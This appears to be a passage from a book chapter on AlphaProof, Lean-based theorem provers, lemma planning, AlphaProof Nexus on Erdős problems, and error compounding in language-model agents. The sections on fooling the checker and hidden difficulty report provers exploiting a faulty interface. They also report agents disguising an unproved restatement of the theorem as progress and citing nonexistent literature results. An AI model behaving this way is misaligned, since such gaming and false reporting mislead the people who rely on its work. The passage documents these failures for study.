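AlphaProof chooses among tactics using nearly the same selection rule as AlphaZero. The main difference is the value term, which is 0.99^(k−1), where k is the estimated number of tactics needed to finish the proof, including the one being considered. A tactic that would finish the proof has a value of 1, while one that would leave ten more tactics has a value of 0.90.

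When a tactic creates several goals, AlphaProof scores the result by the hardest one. Suppose one tactic would leave goals that need ten steps and two steps, while another would leave two goals of six steps each. Both leave twelve steps in total, but AlphaProof scores the first at −10 and the second at −6, so it ranks the second higher. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule over adding up the steps because it encourages splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty.

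The search also gives priority to the unproved goal that looks hardest. If the program can't prove that goal, any work on the easy ones is wasted. Bacchus and Yang gave the same reason for putting likely failures near the top of a hierarchy.

### Eighty million practice problems

In Go, self-play produces an endless variety of positions from the same empty board. A theorem prover has no such starting point, so someone has to supply statements to prove, and mathematicians had written far fewer of them in Lean than in ordinary language.

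DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate problems into Lean. The model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements, partly by translating the same problem in several ways. The translations were often wrong. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, experts judged 60% of the first-attempt translations correct.

A mistranslated statement can still be useful for training. If the translator leaves out the condition that a number is positive, the statement may become false, but AlphaProof can learn by disproving it. The training system therefore randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean checked the result.

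The system mostly assigned problems that the current network solved on some attempts and failed on others. After repeated failures, it also increased the search allowed, from 250 simulations up to a maximum of 16,000. In self-play, the difficulty adjusts automatically because the opponent improves along with the program, but here DeepMind had to design a rule to adjust it.

AlphaProof discarded failed attempts and learned only from the steps of successful proofs and disproofs, whereas HyperTree Proof Search also trained its value function on goals it had failed to prove. AlphaProof's main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, for 20 days. Producing the 80 million statements took roughly another 100,000 TPU-days.

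As training went on, the network needed less search. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more simulations. Jones found a similar trade-off between training and search in Hex.

### Practising on variants of one problem

When search isn't enough, AlphaProof can train further on the problem it is trying to solve. Gemini generates variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and steps of a possible proof. The most promising variants are used to generate more, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the trained network then trains on the variants and the original problem together, using the same loop as before. Hubert and colleagues trace the idea to the mathematician George Pólya, who advised people stuck on a problem to solve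 a related one first.

They tested the system on miniF2F, 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 189 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

| Method | Computation per problem | miniF2F | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
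| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

These scores were far above those of other provers at the time. The best rival that Hubert and colleagues list solved 5.3% of the same Putnam problems. Unlike the comparisons in Go and chess, however, the table can't show how well the network would do alone, because even the top row includes some search.

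More search solved more problems but required far more computation. Increasing the search from two minutes to twelve hours per problem multiplies the computation by 360 and raises the share of Olympiad problems solved by 10.5 percentage points. Training on variants of each problem for 500 TPU-days takes another thousand times as much computation and adds a further 14.6 points. For all 258 Olympiad problems, that comes to about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training run used.

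The results also varied by subject. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% of those in algebra, but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement. Combinatorics problems were also the hardest of the three to translate into Lean. In the test on 50 Olympiad problems, Gemini translated only 33.3% of them correctly, compared with 81.3% of the algebra problems. AlphaProof's weakness in combinatorics may therefore come partly from the difficulty of expressing these problems in Lean.

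### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind also tested AlphaProof on the 2024 Olympiad, freezing the program before the organisers released the problems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. One combinatorics problem was so hard to translate that their first day of attempts failed. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry problem because Mathlib lacked some of the concepts needed to state many such problems.

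Several problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as all the functions with some property. Lean can check a proposed answer but doesn't generate one, so a Gemini model generated 500 candidates, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each. AlphaProof eliminated 99% and 98% of the wrong answers for two of the problems it later solved, but only 7% for the third, the hardest in the competition.

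AlphaProof solved three of its five problems, two in algebra and one in number theory, after training on variants of each for two to three days. One of the three was the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems. Together with AlphaGeometry 2's solution, its solutions scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

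According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), contestants have only two 4.5-hour sessions, and 58 of 609 won gold. The result shows that the system could find proofs that few contestants could, but not that it could find them in the same time or from the same problem sheet.

### Open versions

Kripner and Straka point out that neither DeepMind nor Meta released the data or runnable code for these provers. Their system, NanoProof, closely follows AlphaProof's search, and they made everything public. They trained its 1-billion-parameter network on public mathematical text, on steps from Mathlib, and then for 45 hours on about 97,000 translated problems.

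NanoProof proved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems within 16 attempts each. It outperformed HyperTree Proof Search with about a ninetieth of the computation, but scored far below AlphaProof, which used over 10,000 times as much computation as NanoProof. Three separate training runs scored between 51.2% and 51.6% on the validation problems, so the method is at least repeatable on a small scale. Kripner and Straka acknowledge that NanoProof isn't strong enough for Olympiad or Putnam problems, and they tested the effect of only one of their additions to the search.

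A second open system did better after starting from a pretrained language model. In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter network with an AlphaProof-style search, and it proved 79.9% of the miniF2F test problems within 32 attempts. It solved only 21 of the 660 problems in a larger Putnam set.

Wang and colleagues also found that, as training progressed, proofs took fewer search steps but each step did more, often combining several operations with calls to automatic solvers. A proof with fewer steps therefore doesn't always involve less work. The change suggests that the network was learning to pack larger actions into single tactics, although nobody had given it a list of such actions.

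People had already supplied some large actions for the search to use. One of the proofs that Hubert and colleagues print, for an Olympiad inequality from 2020, has just two main tactics. The first applies a known inequality between averages from Mathlib, and the second calls an automatic solver that does the remaining algebra. The search had to find these two tactics, and existing software did the smaller steps.

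### Proofs that fool the checker

A prover trained on Lean's feedback can learn to exploit errors in that feedback. Kripner and Straka's program applied tactics one at a time through an interface that didn't run Lean's full check on every step. The interface accepted 12 incorrect proofs that their prover found for miniF2F problems. Their paper prints one of these, which Lean rejected when it checked the complete proof.

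They fixed the interface and now check every finished proof separately. AlphaProof also checks finished proofs separately, and confirms that each one relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. These checks are much stronger than any KataGo had for correcting its misjudgement of ring-shaped groups, because Lean can catch a false proof however confident the network is.

Lean can't check whether a statement means what its translator intended. Hubert and colleagues found errors in miniF2F, including false statements and contradictory hypotheses. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a program can correctly prove a statement with such hypotheses without solving the intended problem. They corrected the errors before testing AlphaProof, which is one reason to be careful when comparing its miniF2F scores with those of other systems.

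### What carried over from Go

AlphaProof is an example of transfer in one of the three senses, that of the algorithm carrying over. Its selection rule, value function and cycle of searching and learning from the results all come from AlphaZero, with changes to handle several goals and an unlimited choice of moves. DeepMind trained a new network on mathematics, so the result doesn't show that a trained game player can do anything else.

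AlphaZero's ability to learn without human examples didn't carry over to AlphaProof, which started with human proofs and practised on problems that people had written. This matters for Russell's argument because most areas of life have no collection of a million clearly stated problems to practise on.

AlphaProof also shows that search doesn't need a short list of legal moves. A network trained on enough human work can propose a few good actions from an open-ended set, which Russell's planner would also face. But Lean predicts the result of each action exactly, allows restarts without penalty and reliably checks the final outcome, so AlphaProof can't show whether the algorithm would work without these advantages.

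It is also unclear whether theorem proving needs this kind of search. Kripner and Straka report that language models that write proofs as ordinary text have become extremely strong, and that one of them, Seed-Prover, scored 99.6% on miniF2F, matching AlphaProof's best result. Seed-Prover relies heavily on Lean's feedback, so it isn't a pure test of proving without search. They also cite the developers of another prover, who argue that a simpler search with no value function can beat Monte Carlo tree search if the language model is large enough.

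Search may also work better at the level of proof plans written in ordinary language. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a system that applies tree search to such plans and uses Lean only to score the results. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models with search can match large language models given equal computation, and they think the best approach may combine the two.

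Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that few academic groups could afford to train AlphaProof and that spending days on one problem is too slow. They also note that it has succeeded mainly on competition problems, which draw on a fixed library of known concepts, and that nobody yet knows how well training on variants of a problem would work in research. Research mathematicians also add new concepts to that library, and Hubert and colleagues regard getting a system to do this as a particularly difficult next step.

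## Lemmas as abstract actions in mathematics

Mathematicians usually divide a long proof into lemmas, intermediate results that they prove first and then use as single steps in the larger proof. A lemma therefore works like an abstract action, with the three parts of an option. Its hypotheses determine where it applies, its proof is the way to carry it out, and its conclusion is the state where it ends.

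A lemma has two advantages over most abstract actions. Its result is certain once Lean has accepted the proof, whereas a traveller who takes the train may still arrive late. It also has to be proved only once. After that, using it takes one step, even if the proof took a thousand, whereas the traveller has to make the whole journey each time.

### Proofs without lemmas

A row of dominoes shows how much lemmas can shorten a proof. Suppose domino 0 falls, and whenever a domino falls, the next one falls too. The task is to prove without induction that domino 1,024 falls. A direct proof applies the rule 1,024 times. But two applications of the rule prove the lemma that whenever a domino falls, the one two places further on falls too. Two uses of that lemma prove another about four places, and so on. The tenth lemma covers 1,024 places, so the proof takes 21 steps. With thirty lemmas, a proof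 for domino 1,073,741,824 takes 61 steps.

Removing a lemma means copying its proof into every place that uses it. In this example the proof uses each lemma twice, so the copying doubles the length at every level.

Logicians call the rule behind lemmas *cut*. If some hypotheses prove A, and the same hypotheses plus A prove B, then cut lets us conclude that the hypotheses alone prove B. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that any proof that uses cut in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", can be rewritten without it. The philosopher George Boolos's 1984 essay *Don't Eliminate Cut* responds with an inference whose proof fits on a page with cut, but without cut is too long for anyone to finish writing in the lifetime of the universe.

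Proofs without cut have one advantage for a search program, because every formula in them is built from parts of the theorem, which limits the choices at each step. With cut, the next lemma could be any statement. Lemmas make a proof shorter but raise the branching factor, so a program gains from them only if it can propose good ones. Russell's planner has the same problem with abstract actions.

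### Planning a proof in outline

Lean lets a program write the outline of a proof, which researchers call a *sketch*, before the details. The keyword "sorry" stands in for any missing proof, and Lean checks everything else. For example, a sketch for the theorem that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n might state two lemmas, that n³ − n is divisible by 2 and that it is divisible by 3, and leave both unproved. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the two lemmas before anyone has proved either.

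That check removes one of the main difficulties of hierarchical planning. Each lemma is a complete statement with its own hypotheses, so no proof of the first can make the second unprovable. The check doesn't show that the lemmas are true. A sketch that claimed divisibility by 4 instead of 2 would also pass, because divisibility by 4 and by 3 implies divisibility by 6. But n = 2 gives 6, which isn't divisible by 4, so no program could complete that plan.

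*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) directly compares lemmas with the subgoals of hierarchical reinforcement learning. A large general-purpose language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the sketches. A much smaller prover, with 7 billion parameters, then proved the lemmas one at a time, using earlier lemmas as hypotheses for later ones. This produced complete proofs of hundreds of hard problems that the small prover had failed to solve as a whole.

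Ren and colleagues used these proofs to start training a single 671-billion-parameter model to do both jobs. The model's proofs often departed from its planned lemmas, so early in training the researchers penalised it for leaving any out. They report that this made the proofs more accurate, especially for theorems that need many steps. The finished model proved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems within 8,192 attempts each, but only 49 of 658 Putnam problems.

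After one round of splitting, some lemmas are still too hard to prove. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice et al., 2025) describes a system, built from existing models, that splits those lemmas again. First, a specialised prover makes four attempts at a complete proof. If all four fail, a general language model looks up relevant theorems in Mathlib, writes a proof in ordinary language and turns it into a sketch. The prover then gets four attempts at each lemma in the sketch. If they fail, the general model checks whether the lemma is true and correctly stated. Misstatements are easy to make in Lean, which, for example, defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. The general model then tries to write a short proof itself. It abandons any incorrect attempt longer than 30 lines, because a proof of that length suggests that the lemma needs splitting. If this step also fails, Hilbert repeats the whole procedure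 on the lemma.

| System | Attempts | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 16,384 | 49.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone | 4 | 74.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone | 8,192 | 92.2% |
| Hilbert: Goedel-Prover-V2 with gpt-oss-120b as planner | | 90.8% |
| Hilbert: Goedel-Prover-V2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | | 94.7% |
| Hilbert: Goedel-Prover-V2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner | | 99.2% |

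The last three rows use the same prover and the same procedure, so the 8.4-point difference between them comes from the planner. The choice of prover mattered much less. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Goedel-Prover-V2 with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover, which by itself solves only 61.3% of the problems in four attempts, Hilbert still reached 98.4%. On the Putnam problems, Hilbert solved 462 of 660, while the best publicly available prover at the time had solved 86 of 657.

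*Aristotle* (Harmonic team, 2025) describes a system from the company Harmonic that combines lemma planning with a tree search much like AlphaProof's. A language model writes an informal proof, rearranges it into lemmas with very short proofs, and translates the lemma statements into Lean. The tree search then tries to prove the lemmas and the theorem. If the search fails, the model gets the list back with each lemma marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved lemmas and writes new ones, on the assumption that either the strategy was wrong or the steps were too large.

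The Aristotle system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean, and the system wrote all the lemmas itself. One of its informal proofs confused a sequence that falls at some point with one that falls at every step. Aristotle fixed the mistake while translating the argument into Lean, where the two claims are different statements.

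### How much the lemmas contribute

None of these benchmark scores isolates the effect of splitting a proof into lemmas. Hilbert also uses a stronger language model than the prover it builds on, a search engine for theorems and many rounds of error correction. Varambally and colleagues ran ablations, which remove one component at a time, and credit both the repeated splitting and the theorem search. The Harmonic team reports that lemmas meaningfully improved on tree search alone, but gives no figures in the main text.

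Seed-Prover, from ByteDance, also reached gold-medal standard in 2025 with proofs in Lean. It writes a whole proof and then revises it, whereas Aristotle searches one step at a time. It too breaks problems into lemmas, and it uses the proved ones as context for later work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same standard with proofs in ordinary language, which human judges graded.

A more controlled comparison suggests that lemmas help little without feedback. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gave two recent language models five attempts at each of the 244 miniF2F test problems. It then applied four methods to the problems each model had not solved, 69 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 95 for GPT-6 Luna.

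| Method | Extra problems, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Extra problems, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Write lemma sketches without seeing Lean's errors | 2 | 4 |
| Write whole proofs, reflecting on earlier errors | 30 | 37 |
| Write one tactic at a time, with backtracking | 34 | 44 |
| VERITAS: tree search over partial proofs that Lean has checked | 37 | 53 |

When Lean rejects a proof at some line, VERITAS keeps the steps before that line and searches from there. In one problem, all five initial attempts failed at the same inequality, so the search started from the five steps before it and found another way to prove the inequality. VERITAS located the difficulty from an error message, without planning any lemmas in advance.

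The comparison puts lemma sketches at a disadvantage because that method relied on a fixed set of automatic tactics to fill every gap, while Hilbert and Aristotle use trained provers and revise their lemmas after a failure. Acharya and colleagues also wrote their own versions of the three rival methods. Even so, the result is evidence that splitting a problem is not enough by itself, and that a planner also has to identify which of its subgoals are wrong.

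### AlphaProof Nexus

Competition problems have known solutions and are meant to be solvable within hours. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) tests lemma planning on open problems. Its system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, runs language-model agents that edit a Lean file. The file starts with a theorem and a "sorry" where the proof should be. An agent can add lemmas, definitions and proof steps, but a separate check rejects the file if the theorem has changed.

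The simplest version runs several agents that never communicate. Each uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to edit the file, and Lean checks every edit and returns any errors. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the agent adds a comment on what it has learned and starts a new session from the same file.

The full version adds two things. First, an agent can send unproved lemmas to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. AlphaProof runs here in a mode that uses little compute, typically with 400 simulations per lemma and no training on variants. A disproof is particularly useful because it shows a plan can't work before the agent puts more effort into it.

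Second, the agents share a database of sketches. A new session starts from one sketch, with two others as inspiration. The system chooses sketches by a rule much like AlphaZero's, with a sketch's rating in place of a move's average value. A cheaper language model repeatedly ranks sets of seven sketches by how plausible, clear and original they are, and the system converts these rankings into Elo ratings. The ratings serve as a value function for unfinished plans.

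The result is a two-level hierarchical planner. The upper level searches over proof outlines, and AlphaProof searches over the tactics that fill them in.

### Erdős problem 125

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand open problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues online. Problem 125, open since 1996, involves two sets of numbers. Set A contains the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on). Set B is defined the same way in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on). The problem is to determine whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B have positive *lower density*, which means that, far enough out, they always make up at least some fixed positive fraction of the whole numbers up to that point.

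Counting doesn't settle the question. A has 1,024 members with up to ten digits in base 3, and B has 256 with up to eight digits in base 4. They form 262,144 pairs, and no pair has a sum above 51,369. There are about five pairs for every number in that range, so the sums could in principle cover nearly all of it.

Tsoukalas and colleagues give a condensed record of one session. Gemini reasoned for about five minutes, guessed that the answer was no and wrote a proof sketch with four lemmas. AlphaProof worked on the lemmas for ten minutes and proved the three about the sizes of the sets. It failed to prove the fourth, which stated that the sums have lower density zero and so restated the original problem.

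Gemini described the failed lemma in its notes as too monolithic, then wrote two smaller lemmas. The first stated that the ratio of some power of 3 to some power of 4 can be made as close to 1 as desired, and the second described the gaps that such a pair leaves among the sums. Gemini then rewrote the failed lemma to use both. After four more edits, AlphaProof proved everything that remained in under three minutes.

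Take 3^5 = 243 and 4^4 = 256 as an example. The largest members of A and B below 243 are 121 (11111 in base 3) and 85 (1111 in base 4). They add up to 206, so no number from 207 to 242 is the sum of a member of A and a member of B. A similar gap appears in the next stretch of 243 numbers, but the difference of 13 between 243 and 256 soon shifts the sums enough to fill the gaps.

Closer pairs of powers keep the gaps open for longer. The ratio of the logarithms of 4 and 3 is irrational, which guarantees pairs as close as the proof needs. The proof starts with the fraction of numbers up to some limit N that are sums. It chooses a pair of powers close enough for that N, and calls the smaller one M. The fraction of numbers up to M × N that are sums is at most 0.99 times the fraction up to N. Repeating the argument from each new limit brings the fraction below one in 20,000 after 1,000 rounds,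 and it keeps falling towards zero. The lower density is therefore zero, and the answer to the problem is no.

### Nine problems out of 353

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version on every Erdős problem that volunteers had translated into Lean by early February 2026. It solved 9 of 353 (2.5%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars for each problem solved, not counting what they spent on the other 344. They also tried 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and proved 44 that a manual review found to be correctly stated and previously unproved. A language model had chosen these conjectures partly because they looked suitable for automatic proof, so the 8.9% success rate isn't comparable with the rate for Erdős problems.

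The nine vary in importance. They come from seven numbered problems, two of which have two solved parts each. Two of the nine are variants of the main question, and Erdős never posed one of them. The system found proofs that people had missed, but some were close to known work. An internal OpenAI model independently solved problem 846, and commenters on Bloom's site pointed out that the answer also follows from an argument three mathematicians had already published. The two parts of problem 12 had been open since 1970, and several mathematicians had made partial progress. After the proofs appeared, someone noticed that a small change to a construction in the original paper would have answered both.

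Outside the Erdős problems, the system settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about fifteen years. It also proved that an optimisation algorithm converges faster than anyone had shown. For that proof, it had to choose a schedule of step sizes and prove the result for it at the same time.

### Four designs compared

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues went back to the nine solved problems with simpler versions of the system.

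| Design | Can call AlphaProof | Agents share rated sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | No |
| Basic with AlphaProof | Yes | No |
| Basic with evolution | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

The basic design solved all nine problems. On 125 and 138, the two problems where the full design did best, the full design cost between a half and a fifth as much as the simpler designs. On the other problems in the main comparison, it was about half as cost-efficient as they were. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine, even with about 64 TPU-hours per problem. The basic design also solved none when it used smaller Gemini models, and giving one of those models access to AlphaProof didn't help.

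Most of the ability therefore came from the large language model and Lean's feedback, which surprised Tsoukalas and colleagues. When they planned the project, simple loops had done poorly on competition problems, and they attribute the change partly to better language models. They expect the advantage of the full design to shrink as the models improve.

The experiment shows that these nine problems can be solved without a separate lower-level prover or a shared store of plans. It doesn't show whether they can be solved without lemmas, because the agents in all four designs could write lemmas, and the basic design's instructions encouraged it. The comparison also covers only problems that the full design had already solved, so it can't show whether the basic design would have solved others.

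In research on verified software, added structure helped on different tasks. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) had language models write Lean programs together with proofs that the programs met their specifications. A plain loop with GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95.0% of 423 specifications within 50 model calls. A version that branched into several lines of work solved a wider range of medium-difficulty problems and used fewer tokens, but the plain loop did better on the hardest problems, where Yao thinks uninterrupted work matters most. In AlphaProof Nexus, the more elaborate design had its advantage on some of the hardest problems, but the tasks and systems differ in too many ways to say why the results differ.

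### Plans that hide the difficulty

Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined the highest-rated sketches for a random sample of problems that the full design failed to solve. The agent had often proved everything except one lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words. The first sketch for problem 125 had the same fault. The agent did this despite explicit instructions not to.

Splitting a search saves work only if the pieces are smaller than the whole. If a twelve-step problem becomes three easy lemmas and one that still needs twelve steps, the planner has saved nothing, although the sketch looks like progress because most of its lemmas have proofs. The rating model misjudged sketches like this, much as KataGo's value function misjudged rings of stones. It ranked them highest despite instructions to mark down sketches that left the central insight unproved, perhaps because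 the alternatives were worse.

In other sketches, the agent left a lemma unproved and claimed that it was an established result in the literature, but the researchers found that these results didn't exist. In both cases the "sorry" stayed in the file, so nobody could mistake the sketch for a proof, whereas a business plan has no such marker when its success depends on one unexamined assumption.

### Other recent results on open problems

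Several systems have solved open problems by writing proofs in ordinary language. Tsoukalas and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that resolved several Erdős conjectures, and Erdős problem 1196, which people solved by experimenting with GPT-5.4. In many of these cases, other systems such as Aristotle translated the proof into Lean afterwards, so Lean checked the proof but did not help find it. These successes show that a language model can sometimes plan a research-level proof without a checker testing each lemma along the way.

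Proofs in ordinary language can contain subtle errors, so experts have to check any that nobody has translated into Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest using formal verification to decide which proofs are worth a mathematician's time.

### Lemmas for one proof or for many

A lemma can save work by splitting one search into two, even if it is never used again. It also shortens the proof, but only if the proof uses it more than once. In the domino example, the saving came entirely from reuse. If each lemma had been used only once, copying its proof into place would have added almost nothing to the length.

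The systems described so far are good at the first kind of saving. Problem 125 also has an example of the second, because the argument about gaps applies again at every larger scale. The harder test is whether a machine can build up lemmas while working on one problem and use them on others, as mathematicians have done in Mathlib.

LEGO-Prover, a 2023 system, was an attempt at this. It stored the lemmas it proved in a library that grew to more than 20,000, and looked up relevant ones for each new problem. Its developers reported that the library raised its success rate. A year later, in *Library Learning Doesn't*, Ian Berlot-Attwell, Frank Rudzicz and Xujie Si examined the system's proofs and found that it very rarely reused a stored lemma. Their experiments suggested that the gains came mainly from the extra chances the system had to correct its mistakes.

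AlphaProof Nexus has a more modest memory, which stores every lemma that AlphaProof has proved or disproved so that agents don't have to send the same one twice. A new lemma must match a stored one exactly, including its list of hypotheses. The memory saves computation when several agents working on a problem write the same lemma, but a stored lemma isn't reused when it would solve a slightly different new one.

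A network can also reuse lemmas by learning from them, which citation counts would miss. When Aristotle fails on a hard problem, it can retrain on its attempts at the problem and all the lemmas, then try again. The Harmonic team found that this let lemmas from one sketch help with those from another. Retraining was especially useful for concepts about which Mathlib contains only basic facts, because the network learned to chain those facts together. Unlike a named lemma, this knowledge is not available for others to look up and use.

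During training, Aristotle contributed several missing theorems to the shared library Mathlib, including Niven's theorem, which identifies the angles that have both a rational number of degrees and a rational sine. Other people can now use these theorems in their own proofs. Mathematicians had long known them, though, so Aristotle supplied proofs of useful abstractions that people had already identified.

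Inventing a definition is closer to what Russell means by discovering an abstract action, because a good definition introduces a new concept that later lemmas can use. Aristotle has done this on a small scale. One of its Olympiad problems concerned functions f that satisfy a certain divisibility rule. The system defined the set of primes p for which f(p) is greater than 1, which the problem didn't mention, and used it in several lemmas. For another problem, about a two-player game, it defined the quantity k√2/(2k − 1) and used it to analyse the players' strategies.

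AlphaProof Nexus also built new objects for its proofs. The first part of problem 12 asks for a fairly dense infinite set in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. The agent defined a function that reads a number's base 2 digits as base 3 digits, so 5, which is 101 in base 2, becomes 10. No three of the resulting numbers are evenly spaced, which rules out the most troublesome sums. These numbers also make up set A in problem 125, and mathematicians have long used them for this purpose. The agent had to identify them as useful here and fit them into a larger construction.

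The second part of problem 12 requires a much denser set. The agent solved it with a similar construction that used a denser, unevenly spaced supply of numbers. A solution to the second part also solves the first, but the agent proved the two parts independently because volunteers had entered them as separate theorems, so it could not reuse anything it had built for one in the other.

Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their system's successes are concentrated in fields such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is well developed and problems often divide into manageable subgoals. The system still cannot solve problems that require extensive new theory. For now, its longest plans rely on abstractions that people have added to Mathlib.

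## Language-model agents on long tasks

AlphaProof Nexus relies on abstractions that mathematicians have collected in Mathlib. For ordinary work, language models have a looser equivalent in their training text, which contains many descriptions of how people fixed software, planned trips and ran experiments. A *language-model agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act and receive the results. It plans in words, without a search tree and without options that someone trained or listed beforehand.

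### Plan, act, observe, revise

Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. The agent writes a short plan: reproduce the fault, find the code responsible, change it and run the tests. It then runs a command and reads the output. If the fault appears only when a customer clicks twice, the agent revises its plan and looks at how the page handles clicks. The plan, the commands and the outputs go into the *context*, the text the language model reads before it produces its next action.

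An abstract action such as "find the code responsible" may take an agent fifty commands. The agent has no separate model to predict the outcome, so it relies on what the language model has learned about how such searches usually go. It also tries one course of action at a time and backs out if something fails. This works well for changes to a file, which the agent can restore, but badly for an email it has already sent.

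Long tasks fill up the context. To limit this, the main agent can give a subtask to a *subagent*, a fresh run of a language model with its own context. The subagent runs its own loop and returns a short report. It is much like an option, because the main agent decides when to start it, the subagent chooses the actions, and it stops when it reports back. The main agent can invent a new subtask in a sentence, but it sees only the report. If the subagent fixes the double charge and doesn't mention that it also changed how refunds work, the main agent will plan its next steps on wrong assumptions about the code.

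### How errors build up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability p^n. This probability falls to one half when n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

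People often cite the way errors compound across steps as a reason to doubt that language models can do long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that compounding also makes small improvements in per-step accuracy valuable. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a single-step test, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer.

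To measure execution by itself, Sinha and colleagues removed the need to plan. They gave each language model a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. Yet by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would not have reached that point until turn 69.

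Accuracy per step fell as the runs went on. Part of the decline came from the growing context, which affected larger models less. Another part came from the models' own earlier mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the history, the models made more new mistakes, and larger models were just as susceptible. One possible reason is that a language model learns to continue whatever text it sees, including text full of errors.

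Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem, and they could also complete many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error every 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, which offer many possible actions and often have more than one correct plan.

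The p^n rule also assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right, and a test after each step catches nine errors in ten and lets it try again. The chance of an undetected error falls to about one in 1,000 per step, and the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to nearly 690. An agent that runs software tests or checks its proofs in Lean benefits from this, as long as it can undo the mistakes they find.

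### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied an extreme form of checking to the Tower of Hanoi. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. An agent that gets 99.9% of moves right would typically make its first mistake after about a thousand.

Their system used a separate call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each answer. The call included only the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. For every move, the system kept asking until one answer had three more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

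p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the system has about a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but the language model made repeated errors on some moves. The system therefore also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since those often came from faulty reasoning. It completed all the moves correctly, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

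The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the cost rises little faster than the length of the task. This holds only if each vote covers a small step. If every call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, few answers would be entirely right, and the expected cost would rise about 20,000-fold. Splitting the task keeps the cost from growing exponentially with its length, just as subgoals do in a search.

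However, Meyerson and colleagues gave the system both the strategy and the division into single moves, because they wanted to test execution separately from insight. They leave open how a system could find good decompositions automatically. An ordinary program of a few lines also solves the puzzle. Their result shows that errors need not limit the length of a task once someone has a correct plan with steps small enough for the right answer to win a vote. Many decisions in business or research have several reasonable answers, and the one with the most votes may be wrong.

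### Learning from one reward at the end

Agents can learn to do longer tasks through reinforcement learning, but this is very slow if the only reward comes at the end. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each of 100 steps right will get them all right about once in 38,000 attempts. Until it does, every attempt receives a reward of zero, so training has no basis for preferring one attempt to another.

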